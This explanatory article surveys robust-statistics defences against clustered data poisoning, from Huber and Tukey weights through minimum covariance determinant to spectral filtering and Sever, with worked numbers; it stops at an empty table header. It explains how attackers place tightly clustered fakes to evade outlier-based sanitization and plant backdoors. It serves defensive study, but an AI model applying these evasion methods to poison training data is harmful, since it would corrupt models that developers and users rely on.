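# Do defences that downweight outliers hold against clustered data poisoning?

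## What outlier downweighting is and how clustered fakes get past it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples, called fakes here, before the developer trains the model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known attack of this kind to 2006, against a system that generated signatures of computer worms. Attackers have had many more opportunities since then. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that people who build large datasets often invite in outsiders, whom ordinary computer security tries to keep out. Anyone can put corrupted data on a web page for a crawler to collect, or send samples straight to a chatbot or spam filter that learns from what it receives.

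Surveys such as *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) classify attacks by the attacker's aim. An untargeted attack (also called an "indiscriminate" or "availability" attack) lowers the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack changes the prediction on one or a few inputs and leaves the rest alone. A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In BadNets, a 2017 demonstration, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class; the trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Usage varies, and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) counts backdoors as a kind of targeted attack. An untargeted attack usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, as NIST notes, while targeted and backdoor attacks leave those figures almost unchanged,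 so defenders have much more reason to look for these attacks' fakes in the data.

The other basic quantity is the contamination fraction, ε, which is the fake share of the training set. If 3 examples in a set of 12 are fake, ε is 25 percent. Some researchers, including Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, divide by the number of clean examples instead, which would make the same 3 fakes 33 percent. The two conventions nearly agree when fakes make up only a few percent of the data, which is all that most attackers could hope for.

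### Removing a point, or giving it less weight

A defender who distrusts a training example can delete it before training, which is called data sanitization, or keep it and give it less weight. Deletion is equivalent to a weight of zero. Partial weights come from robust statistics, the branch of statistics that studies estimates a few bad values cannot ruin.

Let r be a point's distance from the centre of the data, in units of their spread, and let c be a constant that the defender picks. The Huber weight is

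min(1, c/|r|).

A point within c of the centre keeps full weight. Beyond c the weight shrinks exactly as fast as the distance grows, so the point's pull on the estimate (weight times distance) stays fixed at c. A value a million units out pulls no harder than one just past the line. The Tukey biweight is

(1 − (r/c)²)² for |r| up to c, and zero beyond.

Here the decline begins at once, and a point past c has no pull. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, describe the resulting estimate of the centre as the value at which all the pulls cancel. One way to find it is to start from the median, compute the weights, take the weighted average as the new centre, and repeat until the centre stops changing.

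Both weights depend only on r. Having fifty other points close by changes a point's weight only if those points have changed the centre or the spread.

Defenders expect harmful points to be outliers because, as Koh and colleagues explain, a fake that closely resembles honest data will not change the model much. By this reasoning, an attacker who wants an effect has to make the fakes different, and a defender can prevent that by discarding whatever looks too different. NIST likewise describes sanitization as relying on fakes being "typically different" from regular samples. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the NSA, CISA, the FBI and partner agencies, recommends anomaly detection before training to remove "statistically deviant patterns", alongside a good deal of advice on tracking where data came from. New defences still use the same idea. For example, *Securing Self-supervised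 Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) removes outliers on the grounds that fakes lie much farther out than clean samples of the same class.

The reasoning is sound, but it concerns only how a fake differs from the honest data and doesn't limit how closely the fakes can resemble one another. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) concludes that defences that assume fakes lie far from clean data are easy to break by placing the fakes near each other.

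### Four families of suspicion score

Before weighting or deleting anything, the defender needs a number for how suspicious each point is. Most such scores belong to one of four families, and Koh and colleagues tested at least one from each:

- **Distance from a centre.** The defender averages each class and distrusts the points farthest from their own class average. A variant, the "slab" score, measures only along the line that joins the two class averages, on the theory that the other directions hardly matter to the classifier.
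- **Distance from neighbours.** The score is the distance to the k-th nearest other point, with k set to 5 in their experiments.
- **Training loss.** The defender trains a first model on everything, unfiltered, and distrusts the examples it fits worst.
- **Distance from a subspace.** Honest data with thousands of features often lie close to a flat surface of far fewer dimensions. The defender finds the best-fitting surface (by singular value decomposition) and scores each point by how far it sticks out.

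The defender then discards the highest scorers, 5 percent of each class in their experiments. In every case the defender has to calibrate the scores on the same mixture of honest data and fakes being scored, because no guaranteed clean copy is available. A clustered attack, whose fakes sit close together in whatever space the defence inspects, can exploit this.

Clustered fakes easily get past neighbour distance because each has other fakes beside it. With the subspace score, a concentrated group is more likely to tilt the fitted subspace towards itself, which makes its members stick out less. With the loss score, fitting one member of a tight group means fitting all of them, so it reduces the training loss more than fitting one isolated point. These last two effects are only tendencies, and they can fail if the cluster is too small or awkwardly placed. Defences based on class averages are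 harder to get past. When ε is small and the honest points lie close together, a cluster barely changes the average or the radius around it.

Koh and colleagues summarise the difference as one between detectors that overfit the data and detectors that underfit them, though they concede that this division is "neither precise nor rigorous". Their attacks both cluster the fakes to get past the first group and optimise them within the permitted radius to get past the second. With 3 percent fakes, the attacks raised a spam filter's error from 3 to 24 percent.

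### A worked example

Suppose nine honest values run from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. A defender gives each value the classical outlier score, its distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation, and flags any value that scores above 2.5, a customary cutoff.

One fake at 30 raises the mean to 3 and the standard deviation to 9.1. The fake scores about 3, so the rule catches it. Adding two more fakes, at 30.1 and 30.2, raises the mean to 7.5 and the standard deviation to 13.1. Each of the three fakes then scores about 1.7, so the rule flags nothing.

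Statisticians call it masking when outliers distort the estimates of centre and spread so badly that the resulting scores no longer expose them. This can happen without an attacker, as Rousseeuw and Hubert show by plotting body weight against brain weight for 28 animal species, three of them dinosaurs. The ellipse that should contain the normal animals stretches so far towards the dinosaurs that they lie near its edge. When Rousseeuw and Hubert fit the ellipse to the most compact majority of the points instead, the dinosaurs fall well outside it. Clustering makes masking worse, as *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) found in simulations that compared dispersed outliers with densely packed ones.

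Moving the fakes farther out would not expose them either. Suppose a share ε of the data sits at a single value, a distance D from the honest average. Those points lie (1 − ε)D from the overall mean, and the standard deviation is at least D√(ε(1 − ε)), so their score cannot exceed √((1 − ε)/ε) for any D. This limit is 1.73 at 25 percent contamination and drops below 2.5 once ε passes about 14 percent. At 3 percent it is 5.7, so even this crude score can catch a small cluster if the cluster is far enough away. The example therefore depends on its high contamination, and not every clustered attack would evade the score so easily.

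The standard fix is to replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD is the median of the points' distances from their median, and it is multiplied by 1.4826 to match the standard deviation on bell-shaped data. With the three fakes at 30, the median is 0.75 and the scaled MAD is 2.22. The fakes now score about 13, which is high enough for the defender to catch them.

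Unlike the mean, the median and MAD have a high breakdown point. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of contaminated data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. One bad value is enough for the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n, which approaches zero as the dataset grows. For the median and the MAD it is about 50 percent, the best possible, because past one half the fakes are the majority. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved the same one-half breakdown point for a family of estimators, including those that use the Huber weight, in which a data point's pull is bounded and never decreases with distance.

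A breakdown point of one half means only that an attacker with a quarter of the data can't shift the estimate *arbitrarily* far. If the attacker moves the three fakes in to 6, 6.1 and 6.2, the median and the scaled MAD stay at 0.75 and 2.22, but the fakes now score between 2.36 and 2.45 and pass. A lone fake at 6 would have scored 3.1 and failed. Measured against only the nine honest values, all three would have scored above 4, but together they shift the centre a little and widen the spread by half.

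The table compares the two clusters. The honest data are centred at 0, and the weights use common textbook settings, with the spread fixed at the scaled MAD.

| | Fakes at 30, 30.1, 30.2 | Fakes at 6, 6.1, 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score by mean and standard deviation (cutoff 2.5) | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Score by median and scaled MAD (cutoff 2.5) | 13 | 2.4 |
| Distance to second-nearest neighbour (honest points: 0.5 to 1) | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
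| Centre, plain mean | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Centre, Huber weights (c = 1.345) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Centre, Tukey weights (c = 4.685) | 0.0 | 1.1 |

With Huber weights, the two clusters shift the centre by the same amount because the pull of each fake has reached its maximum in both cases. With Tukey weights, an attacker does more damage by using less extreme fakes. The far cluster has no effect, while the near one shifts the centre by more than one unit because each of its fakes keeps about six tenths of its weight.

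Neighbour distance performs worst. A fake's second-nearest neighbour is at most 0.2 away, while an honest point's is at least 0.5 away, so the score ranks the fakes as the least suspicious points in the set, whether the cluster is at 30 or at 6. Switching to the third-nearest neighbour exposes both clusters. A fake's third neighbour has to be an honest point, which is at least 28 units away from the far cluster and 4 from the near one, while an honest point's third neighbour is at most 1.5 away. The attacker can hide either cluster again by adding a fourth fake to it.

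This pattern is general, give or take one point depending on whether a point counts as its own neighbour. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) proves it for the local outlier factor, a popular score that compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. When k is no larger than the cluster, outliers and honest points get the same expected score. The detector in *Anomaly Detection in High Dimensional Data* (2019) can likewise detect a cluster only if it has fewer than k members. One dataset that Koh and colleagues attack holds 4,137 emails, so 3 percent means about 124 fakes. A defender could raise k above that, but would then also start to distrust any honest kind of email with fewer than 124 examples.

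Many other detectors have the same weakness. *McCatch* (Sánchez Vinces, Cordeiro and Faloutsos, 2024) lists fourteen that miss small groups of outliers whose members have close neighbours, including the widely used isolation forest and several based on neural networks. Its own method measures how far a whole group lies from the nearest point outside it, and so treats a tight, remote group as suspicious because it is a group. To avoid flagging large honest groups too, it needs a limit on group size, by default a tenth of the data. In the twelve-value example that limit comes to two points, so the method would miss a cluster of three.

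The twelve-number example has one dimension and a quarter of its points are fake, whereas a real training set has thousands of dimensions and its contamination fraction may be well under 1 percent. Smaller contamination favours the defender, at least when the score measures distance from a centre. It is much less clear whether extra dimensions help the defender or the attacker. The example therefore leaves open which scores fail, against which clusters, and at what contamination fraction.

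## Theory of estimators that measure distance from one centre

Statisticians usually study such questions in a model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964. Each data point comes from the honest distribution F with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution H with probability ε, so the dataset as a whole follows

(1 − ε)F + εH.

The attacker may choose any H, including one that puts every fake at the same point. The defender knows neither H nor which points came from it.

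Suppose F is a standard normal distribution, with centre 0 and standard deviation 1, and the defender estimates the centre by the median. An attacker who wants to push the median to the right puts all the fakes to the right of it. Half the data must lie below the median m, and that half is now entirely honest. If Φ(m) is the share of a standard normal distribution below m, then (1 − ε)Φ(m) = 1/2, so the median moves to

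m = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

This is about 0.07 at 5 percent contamination, 0.14 at 10 percent and 0.43 at 25 percent. Huber proved that no estimate that shifts along with the data has a smaller worst case, as Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001) recount in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*.

Scattered fakes do as much harm here as clustered ones, because the formula doesn't depend on where the fakes lie, as long as they are to the right of the median.

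Huber weights behave in much the same way. They cap the pull of each fake at c but don't cap the total. With the usual c of 1.345, 100 distant fakes among 1,000 points have a combined pull of 134.5, and the estimate settles about 0.18 from the true centre, where the opposite pull of the honest points balances it. Collecting more data doesn't help if the share of fakes stays the same. Fraiman and colleagues computed 95 percent confidence intervals around Huber's estimate on simulated normal data, with all the contamination at the value 4. At 10 percent contamination, the intervals contained the true centre 91 percent of the time in samples of 20 but only 39 percent in samples of 200, because the larger samples gave narrower intervals around the same wrong value.

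### Near clusters and far clusters

In the twelve-value example, the near cluster shifted the Tukey biweight's estimate and the far one did not, because a value's pull rises with distance and then falls to zero. At distance r, up to c, the pull is r(1 − (r/c)²)², which peaks at r = c/√5. With c at 4.685, the peak is at about 2.1, where the pull is 1.34, almost exactly the cap under Huber weights. The pull falls to 1.04 at a distance of 3, 0.29 at 4 and zero from 4.685 onward. An attacker therefore wants every fake about 2.1 units from the estimate and on the same side of it, so the fakes end up close together. Scattered fakes would mostly land where the pull is weaker.

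Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, measured the difference in simulations. In one set, 20 of 100 points were identical fakes, placed either 1 or 3 units beyond the largest honest value. These distances put the cluster, on average, about 3.4 or 5.4 standard deviations from the honest centre. The table gives the resulting error in the estimated centre.

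| Estimate | Near cluster | Far cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.685 | 1.085 |
| Median | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| Huber weights, true spread known | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| Biweight, true spread known | 0.305 | 0.001 |
| Huber weights, spread estimated by the MAD | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| Biweight, spread estimated by the MAD | 0.516 | 0.196 |

The median's error matches the formula's value of 0.319. The biweight performs almost perfectly against the far cluster if the defender knows the spread of the honest data, but in practice the defender has to estimate it from the contaminated data. By Klooster and Nielsen's formula, the median absolute deviation (MAD) comes out about 38 percent too large when a fifth of the data lie far out on one side. This raises the cutoff from 4.7 to about 6.5 standard deviations of the honest data, so even the far cluster keeps some weight.

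Klooster and Nielsen also prove that the biweight's error approaches zero as the sample grows. The proof assumes that the nearest fake moves ever farther out, but an attacker has no reason to place fakes that way. Distance matters similarly in regression. *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* (2014) describes a simulation that moved a point cluster around a regression line. The bias was negligible when the cluster was very close to the line or far from it, and appreciable only at intermediate distances.

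The biweight estimate also depends on where the calculation starts, because the pulls can cancel in more than one place. In the twelve-value example with fakes near 30, the cutoff is 10.4 units from the current estimate. Starting from the median gives a final estimate of 0. If the defender starts at 30 instead, every honest value is at least 28 units away and has no weight, so the estimate ends at 30.1, the average of the three fakes. A defender who found both solutions could easily choose between them, because the good one fits nine points and the bad one fits three. *Redescending M-estimators and Deterministic Annealing* (2010) describes this dependence on the starting point as a drawback that comes with such estimators' resistance to extreme outliers.

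Statisticians often handle this in two stages, first computing a resistant but imprecise "S-estimate" and then refining it to make it more precise. The refinement can't repair a bad first estimate. For regression, *On the maximum bias functions of MM-estimates and constrained M-estimates of regression* (2007) shows that the second stage does not improve on the worst-case bias of the first. A poor estimate of the spread also does damage. When 40 percent of the points were fake, Klooster and Nielsen found that the biweight settled on the fake cluster if they set the spread below about 0.65 of its true value.

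### Why a distant cluster can look central

With many features, the defender has to combine distances along different directions. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which compares a point's distance from the centre with the spread of the data in that direction. For a point x, an estimated centre m and an estimated covariance matrix S (which records the variance of each feature and how the features vary together), its square is

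(x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m).

With a single feature, this is the square of the classical outlier score. Rescaling or rotating the data doesn't change it, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of units.

The trouble begins when the defender computes S from contaminated data. Rocke and Woodruff (1996), in *Identification of Outliers in Multivariate Data*, start from the covariance of a mixture. Let the honest data have mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, and let a share ε of fakes have mean μ₀ + μ and covariance Ω. The expected mean of the whole set is then μ₀ + εμ, and its expected covariance is

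(1 − ε)Σ₀ + εΩ + ε(1 − ε)μμᵀ.

The last term grows with the square of the fakes' distance from the honest centre, but only along the line joining the two. A distant cluster therefore inflates the estimated spread in the same direction in which the defender needs to detect it.

Suppose first that the defender has a good metric, meaning a covariance matrix close to Σ₀. In coordinates where the honest data have variance 1 in every direction, a fake's expected squared distance from the honest centre is the squared displacement of the fakes' centre plus the sum of the fakes' variances along the axes. For a fixed displacement and a fixed overall size, which Rocke and Woodruff measure by the product of those variances, the sum is smallest when all the variances are equal. The fakes are therefore hardest to find when they have the same shape as the honest data. A long, thin group of the same size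 would have members that stick out along its length.

If the defender fits S to all the data, compactness becomes the attacker's main advantage. The extreme case is a point mass, with every fake at distance η along the first of p axes. The overall mean lies at εη on that axis. By the mixture formula, the variance is (1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)η² along the first axis and 1 − ε along each of the others.

A fake differs from the overall mean by (1 − ε)η on the first axis and by nothing on the others. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is

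(1 − ε)²η² / [(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)η²],

which tends to (1 − ε)/ε as η grows. This is the square of the limit on the classical score in one dimension, and adding features does nothing to raise it.

An honest point varies in every direction. On the first axis its expected contribution is (1 + ε²η²) over the same denominator, which tends to ε/(1 − ε). Each of the other p − 1 axes contributes 1/(1 − ε). The total tends to

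(p − 1 + ε)/(1 − ε).

The fakes score lower than the average honest point when (1 − ε)/ε < (p − 1 + ε)/(1 − ε). Multiplying out gives (1 − ε)² < ε(p − 1 + ε), which simplifies to

ε > 1/(p + 1).

With 20 features, the threshold is 4.8 percent. At 10 percent contamination, each fake point scores 9 and an honest point scores about 21 on average, so deleting the points with the highest scores removes honest data. In the next table, contamination stays at 3 percent and the number of features varies.

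| Features (p) | Threshold 1/(p + 1) | Score of a fake | Average score of an honest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 32 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 32 | 20 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 32 | 102 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 32 | 1,030 |

Extra features therefore help the attacker against this score, even at low contamination.

The fakes need not be identical. They can have the same shape as the honest data but only λ times its variance. Rocke and Woodruff derive the λ at which distant fakes and honest points have the same expected score. With 20 features and 10 percent fakes, λ is 0.55, so any distant cluster less than about three quarters as wide as the honest data looks more central than the honest data. With 1,000 features, λ is 0.99, so the attacker hardly needs to compress the cluster. Fakes with the full honest spread score higher on average than honest points, by 8.9 points at 10 percent contamination. But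 honest scores have a standard deviation of about 6 with 20 features and 45 with 1,000, so the two groups overlap more as the number of features grows.

All of this comes from fitting the covariance. A defence that measures straight-line distance from the average, like the class-average defence in Koh and colleagues' experiments, would catch a minority cluster in any number of dimensions if the cluster were far enough away. However, its results would depend on the units of the features, and it could still miss a cluster at a more ordinary distance.

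Downweighting suspicious points while estimating S does not remove the threshold. Tyler (1986), in *Breakdown Properties of the M-Estimators of Multivariate Scatter*, studied covariance estimates that limit each point's contribution, as Huber weights limit its pull. The contributions must average p, or about one unit per direction, so the limit K must be larger than p. A distant repeated point contributes all of K along one direction, so the estimate breaks down once εK exceeds that direction's one unit. No choice of K gives a breakdown point above 1/(p + 1). Tyler attributed this low figure mainly to contamination that lies in a plane through the centre, of which a repeated point is the extreme case. Without such contamination, some of these estimates can withstand fakes that make up almost half the data.

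### Fitting the most compact majority

The standard way to keep outliers from distorting the centre and covariance is to fit both to the most compact majority of the points. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) method does this by finding the h points, at least half of the data, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) applies it to 13 measurements on 59 Italian wines. Ordinary Mahalanobis distances flag none of the wines, while the MCD distances clearly flag seven. When h is near half the data, the breakdown point is close to 50 percent, provided there are many more points than features.

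Points outside the subset have no effect on the distances of other points, so a more extreme outlier can't mask a milder one. *A unified approach to outlier identification for mixed-type continuous/ordinal data* (2026) makes this observation and adds that the method implicitly assumes a subset free of outliers. Whether the subset is clean depends on its size and on where the fakes are. Li and Jin (2026), in *Initial Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation*, analyse a small share ε of fakes at a single point. If a share q of the honest data lies closer to the centre than that point, a subset can exclude the fakes only if it holds at most about (1 − ε)q of the data. With 5 percent fakes placed just outside the inner 90 percent of honest points, that limit is about 86 percent, so a defender can exclude them by keeping 75 percent of the data but not by keeping 95 percent.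 If only half the honest data lie closer in than the fakes, the limit falls below one half and no permitted subset size is safe.

Finding the subset is also hard. There are too many subsets to check, so the usual algorithm starts from p + 1 random points, fits a mean and covariance to them, keeps the h nearest points, and repeats. Hubert and colleagues note that the determinant never increases between rounds, but that the process may stop before reaching the true minimum, so the algorithm tries many starts. If 10 percent of the points are fakes, about one start in nine is free of them with 20 features, and about one in 42,000 with 100 features.

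Rocke and Woodruff combined an MCD search with several other steps and tested how much the arrangement of the fakes matters. Their data had 400 points in 20 dimensions, with the fakes far enough out that they hardly overlapped the honest points. Success meant finding at least 90 percent of the fakes. The success rates in the table come from a statistical model they fitted to their simulations.

| Share of fakes | One cluster | Two clusters | Four clusters | Each fake in its own direction |
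|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 35% | 4.1% | 70.4% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 40% | 0.1% | 7.5% | 81.9% | 100% |
| 45% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 13.4% | 100% |

Splitting one cluster into two made the defender's task much easier, and scattered fakes were never a problem. These are very large amounts of contamination, however. With more data, the method could reliably handle 20 to 25 percent contamination in 40 dimensions, where the 1/(p + 1) threshold is 2.4 percent. A few percent of distant fakes in data with a few dozen features should not defeat a method like this.

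The MCD is harder to apply to training data with thousands of features. Hubert and colleagues recommend at least five points per feature, which would limit a dataset of 4,137 emails to about 800 features, though they describe a modified version for larger problems. Rocke (1996), in *Robustness properties of S-estimators of multivariate location and shape in high dimension*, showed that even some estimators with breakdown points approaching 50 percent fail to reject points far from the bulk of the data.

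Rocke and Woodruff also offer a much simpler way to detect a point mass, which is to look at pairwise distances. A point mass is the hardest case for distance from the sample mean, but it is easy to find from pairwise distances because so many pairs are at distance zero. Their algorithm first deletes exact duplicates, much as developers remove duplicates from web text. This is the reverse of the neighbour-distance score, because it treats closeness as suspicious. An attacker can get past a check for exact duplicates by adding a little noise. Getting past a comparison of all pairwise distances takes a wider cluster. However, with 1,000 features and 10 percent fakes, a cluster with 99 percent of the honest data's variance is still compact enough to pass the Mahalanobis test, and the distances within it would barely differ from those between honest points. A follow-up, *Multivariate Outlier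 Detection and Cluster Identification*, reports that outlier detection improves when the defender also looks for clusters explicitly.

In principle, high dimensions needn't favour the attacker this much, at least when the defender only wants the centre. Tukey's median, which extends the ordinary median to many features, scores each candidate centre by the smallest share of the data that any cut through it leaves on one side, and picks the candidate with the highest score. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) gives its worst bias in two or more dimensions as Φ⁻¹((1 + ε)/(2(1 − ε))). At 10 percent contamination this is 0.28 however many features there are, twice the figure for one dimension. But *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2017) shows that taking the median of each feature separately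 can produce a squared error of order pε², where p is the number of features, and the geometric median also gets worse as p grows. The obstacle is computation. Chen and colleagues extend Tukey's idea to covariance matrices, and consider the resulting estimator practical only up to about ten features.

### What the theory assumes about the data

Nearly all of these results require more than half the data to come from one well-behaved population, such as a multivariate normal distribution. A large collection of emails or web pages has many legitimate clusters, and a small legitimate group far from the majority looks just like an attack. Rocke and Woodruff acknowledge that their "bad" data may come from a distinct subpopulation. A defender who deletes every such group may lose the only examples of a rare language.

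The 50 percent ceiling on breakdown points rests on the assumption that the estimate shifts along with the data. Davies and Gather (2005) point out in *Breakdown and Groups* that a defender who knows the range in which the centre must lie can use an estimate without this property and reach a breakdown point of 100 percent. Outside knowledge can therefore help more than a better formula, though keeping an estimate within a known range does not make it accurate.

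The theory also concerns the centre and shape of the data, so it is of little use for predicting how a model trained on them will behave. A shift of 0.14 standard deviations in the centre might make no difference to a classifier. But a backdoor attack can succeed while leaving the centre and covariance of a large dataset almost unchanged, because it needs only enough fakes to teach the model the trigger.

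## Theory of estimators that look for suspicious directions

A distant cluster can pass the Mahalanobis test because it inflates the variance along the line between itself and the clean data, and the test then divides by that variance. A defender who checks the variance before dividing by it can treat the inflation as a warning. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) built on this idea to give the first efficient estimators whose error doesn't grow with the number of features.

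### Why each fake looks normal

Suppose the honest data follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in each of d independent features. A point's squared distance from the centre is a sum of d squares that average 1 each, so a typical point lies about √d away. With d = 10,000, that distance is 100, and nearly every honest point lies between 98 and 102.

Suppose 5 percent of the data are fakes, all at one point 100 units from the centre. Honest points are typically about as far out, so distance alone doesn't reveal the fakes. But the honest points lie in all directions and cancel out in the mean, while the fakes all shift it the same way. The shift is εr, where ε is the fraction of fakes and r is their distance from the honest centre, so here it is 5 units. That is large, because an honest point rarely lies even 3 units out along any one direction picked in advance.

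Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that pruning by distance can remove only points well beyond √d, since a stricter cutoff would discard honest data. They add that a defender who wants to estimate the mean doesn't need to find every fake. If 1,000 fakes among 20,000 points lay 100 units out in random directions, they would mostly cancel and move the mean by only about 0.16. To move it much further, the fakes must lie in roughly the same direction, which they call a "conspiracy".

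Fakes at a single point would still be easy to find from pairwise distances. An attacker can avoid this by giving the fakes the same noise as honest points in every feature and shifting the whole group by 10 units. Each fake is then about 100.5 units from the honest centre, and any two points, honest or fake, are about 141 units apart. The remaining differences are smaller than the natural variation between honest points, so neither distance to the centre nor distance to neighbours can reliably identify a fake, but the mean still moves by 0.5 units.

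### Why simple medians don't solve the problem

A defender could take the median of each feature separately. The attacker can then put the cluster on the diagonal, where a distance of 100 means 1 unit in each of the 10,000 features. By the formula for the one-dimensional median, each feature's median moves by 0.066. Over 10,000 features, these shifts combine to 0.066 × √10,000 = 6.6, a larger error than the plain mean gives. A cluster along a single feature's axis would move only that feature's median, but the attacker can avoid this case by choosing the direction.

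The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. Each data point pulls on it with strength 1, however far away it is, and the pulls cancel at the solution. Suppose the solution has moved a distance t towards the cluster. Every fake pulls with its full strength along that line. The honest points lie almost at right angles to the line, so each pulls back along it with an average strength of only about t/√d. Setting ε equal to (1 − ε)t/√d gives

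t = ε√d/(1 − ε),

or 5.3 in the example. Moving the fakes a million units away would not change this.

Diakonikolas and Kane note that both errors are of order ε√d. Tukey's median avoids the factor of √d by checking every direction, which takes far too long with this many features.

### How a cluster raises the variance

When every fake lies at one point, at distance r from the honest mean, the variance along the line between them is the same as in the Mahalanobis calculation:

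(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)r².

With ε at 5 percent and r at 100, this is 0.95 + 475, or about 476, compared with about 1 for honest data. The table shows the effect of moving the cluster closer.

| Distance of the cluster (r), at 5% fakes | Shift of the mean | Variance in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 44 |
| 100 | 5 | 476 |

Any shift in the mean also implies a minimum rise in variance, however the attacker arranges the fakes, so checking the variance helps against attacks the defender has not foreseen. Suppose the fakes shift the mean by δ in some direction. Their average position in that direction, measured from the honest mean, must be δ/ε, so they add at least ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the average squared position. Spreading them out along the direction adds more. A tight cluster is therefore the attacker's best option, because it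 causes the smallest rise in variance for a given shift, but even that rise is large unless the shift is small. If the defender accepts variances up to 1.5, the attacker can place the cluster at most about 3.4 units out, which moves the mean by 0.17 instead of 5.

For a fixed r, the rise is nearly proportional to ε, so a backdoor attack with a few hundred fake documents among millions may cause a barely detectable rise.

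### The spectral filter

The defender doesn't have to try every direction to find the suspicious one. The top eigenvector of the covariance matrix is the direction in which the data vary most, and its eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. Standard software computes both quickly. The spectral filter then works as follows:

1. Discard points that are obviously too far away.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining points.
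3. Find the top eigenvector and its eigenvalue.
4. If the eigenvalue is about what honest data would produce, stop and return the mean.
5. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along the top eigenvector.
6. Remove the highest-scoring points, or reduce their weight, and go back to step 2.

The choice of cutoff in step 6 depends on what the defender knows about the honest data. If the honest data are normally distributed, only about 0.3 percent of them should lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. A defender who finds 4 percent there can remove them all, because most are fakes. A defender who knows only an upper limit on the honest variance can draw the cutoff uniformly at random between zero and the highest score, which makes a point's chance of removal proportional to its score. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, when the variance is abnormally high,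 fakes hold at least half of the total score among the most extreme share ε of the points. A round that scores only those points therefore loses some honest data, but on average it removes at least as many fakes as honest points.

The large cluster in the example is easy to remove. Each fake is 95 units from the contaminated mean and scores 9,025, while honest points average about 26 and almost never exceed 100. A random cutoff has about a 99 percent chance of removing every fake and no honest point. The Mahalanobis test, which uses the same covariance matrix, would score each fake at about 19 and an average honest point at about 10,500.

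The filter can stop before it has removed every fake, because the remaining fakes can't shift the mean much once the variance is small enough in every direction. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that if no direction has variance above 1 + λ, the mean of the remaining points is off by at most on the order of δ + √(ελ), where δ is how far the mean of the honest points can shift when someone deletes a share ε of them.

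*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) tested the filter on simulated data with 10 percent fake points and 100 to 400 features. The errors of the plain mean, distance-based pruning and the geometric median all grew with the number of features. The filter's error was almost the same as the error from averaging only the honest points.

Two clusters can be harder for the filter than one, the reverse of what Rocke and Woodruff found for their method based on the most compact majority. Deshmukh, Liu and Veeravalli (2021), in *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions*, warn that with two clusters, a filter that examines one direction at a time may remove many honest points. They tested this with 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, placing two equal clusters of fakes at right angles to each other, both at a distance of 10, which is typical of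 honest points. With 10 percent fakes, the filter's estimate was 0.12 from the average of the honest points. Their own method, which looks for the smallest set of removals that brings every variance below a limit, came within 0.013. The filter's error was still modest, since leaving all the fakes in would have moved the mean by about 0.7. The new method also has a more practical advantage, because it works without ε being specified in advance, provided that ε is below about 29 percent.

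### Sever, a filter for trained models

A defender usually cares more about the model than about the mean of its training data. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) therefore applies the filter to gradients. An example's gradient measures how a small change in each model parameter would change the model's error on that example. Training stops at parameters where the gradients roughly cancel. The fakes can move that stopping point far only if their gradients are large and point in a consistent direction, which is the pattern the spectral filter detects.

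Sever first trains a model on all the data and computes every example's gradient at the final parameters. It subtracts the average gradient, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, and scores each example by the square of its gradient's component along that direction. It then removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains. Two poisoned examples can look different as inputs and still have similar gradients, so they may form a cluster that doesn't appear in the raw data.

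If the honest gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, Sever finds parameters where the size of the true average gradient is at most of order σ√ε, plus any error from the training procedure. For convex problems, where every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum, this bound also limits the model's excess error.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on a regression task that predicts drug activity from 410 features and on the Enron spam data, which have 5,116 features. They counted fakes as a share of the clean data. The fakes in the drug task were copies of one chosen point with a little noise added, so they formed a cluster. For spam, they ran the attack by Koh and colleagues with many settings and recorded each defence's worst result.

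| Test | Error without fakes | Sever | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
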